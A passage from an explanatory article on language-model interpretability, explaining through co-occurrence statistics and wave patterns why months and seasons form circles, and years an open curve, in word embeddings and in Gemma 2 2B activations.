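Each row is the row above it, shifted one place to the right. The components of such a table are always waves. Multiplying the table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0), which is high in spring and low in autumn, gives (1.2, 0, −1.2, 0). This is the same pattern multiplied by 1.2, so its strength is 1.2. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), high in summer and low in winter, also has a strength of 1.2. A faster wave, (1, −1, 1, −1), has a strength of only 0.4. The remaining component has a strength of 2 but is the same for every season, so subtracting the average vector removes it.

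As in the attribute model of analogies, a word's coordinates are its values in these patterns, each scaled by the square root of that pattern's strength. In the two strongest remaining patterns, the seasons lie in order around a circle, with spring at (0.77, 0), summer at (0, 0.77), autumn at (−0.77, 0) and winter at (0, −0.77).

For a cycle of $n$ words, where $C(d)$ is the entry for two words $d$ steps apart, the wave that completes $k$ turns per cycle has the strength

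$$\lambda_k=\sum_{d=0}^{n-1}C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{n}$$

If words occur together less as the interval between them grows, slow waves are stronger than fast ones. The slowest pair of waves then gives the main circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it. The two waves in that pair are equally strong because no month stands out in the counts as the start of the year. A single direction therefore can't represent the time of year, and a model that kept only one of the two waves would confuse spring with autumn or summer with winter.

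### Matches in embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word vectors built from 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and with activations in Gemma 2 2B. The months formed a circle in both. For the word vectors, they had to leave "May" out when finding the main components, because "may" is also a verb and this distorts the counts. In Gemma, the surrounding words make clear that "May" is a month. The theory usually predicted the relative sizes of the waves correctly, but not their absolute size.

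The theory also covers concepts that don't wrap around, such as the years from 1700 to 2020. For these it predicts an open curve with ripples. The Wikipedia vectors formed one, with kinks at the two world wars, where heavy coverage breaks the symmetry. The curve's first component changes slowly from one end of the range to the other, and adding faster waves brings the total closer to a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that a linear probe can therefore read the year, with an error that shrinks as the probe uses more components. In the Wikipedia vectors, the error shrank at the predicted rate. This could also explain why a probe read Claude's character count accurately even though the counts lie on a curve.

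The months form a circle even without data on how often they appear near each other. When the researchers set every entry for a pair of months to its chance level, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, in vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Words like "ski" and "beach" occur more with some months than others, and those counts are enough to recover the months' order. A table of just the 12 months and ten seasonal words also produced a circle, but a table with number words instead of seasonal ones did not. Counts with other words also explain why gender offsets survived the removal of pairs like "king" and "queen".

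The same account of word counts explains both directions and circles. An attribute with two values, such as singular or plural, adds one pattern to the table, which produces a direction, while an attribute whose values form a cycle adds two equally strong patterns, which produce a circle. The theory behind parallel offsets therefore also predicts which attributes a single direction should fail to represent. Researchers knew about the circle of months before the theory explained it, but the theory's prediction of the year probe's error rate was new.

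The proofs apply to word embeddings, and the agreement with Gemma is empirical. The theory also doesn't predict how a model will use a shape. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a circle for months but adds them in base 10. Word counts can't explain the onion either, because that experiment used random tokens, which had no pattern of co-occurrence to learn.
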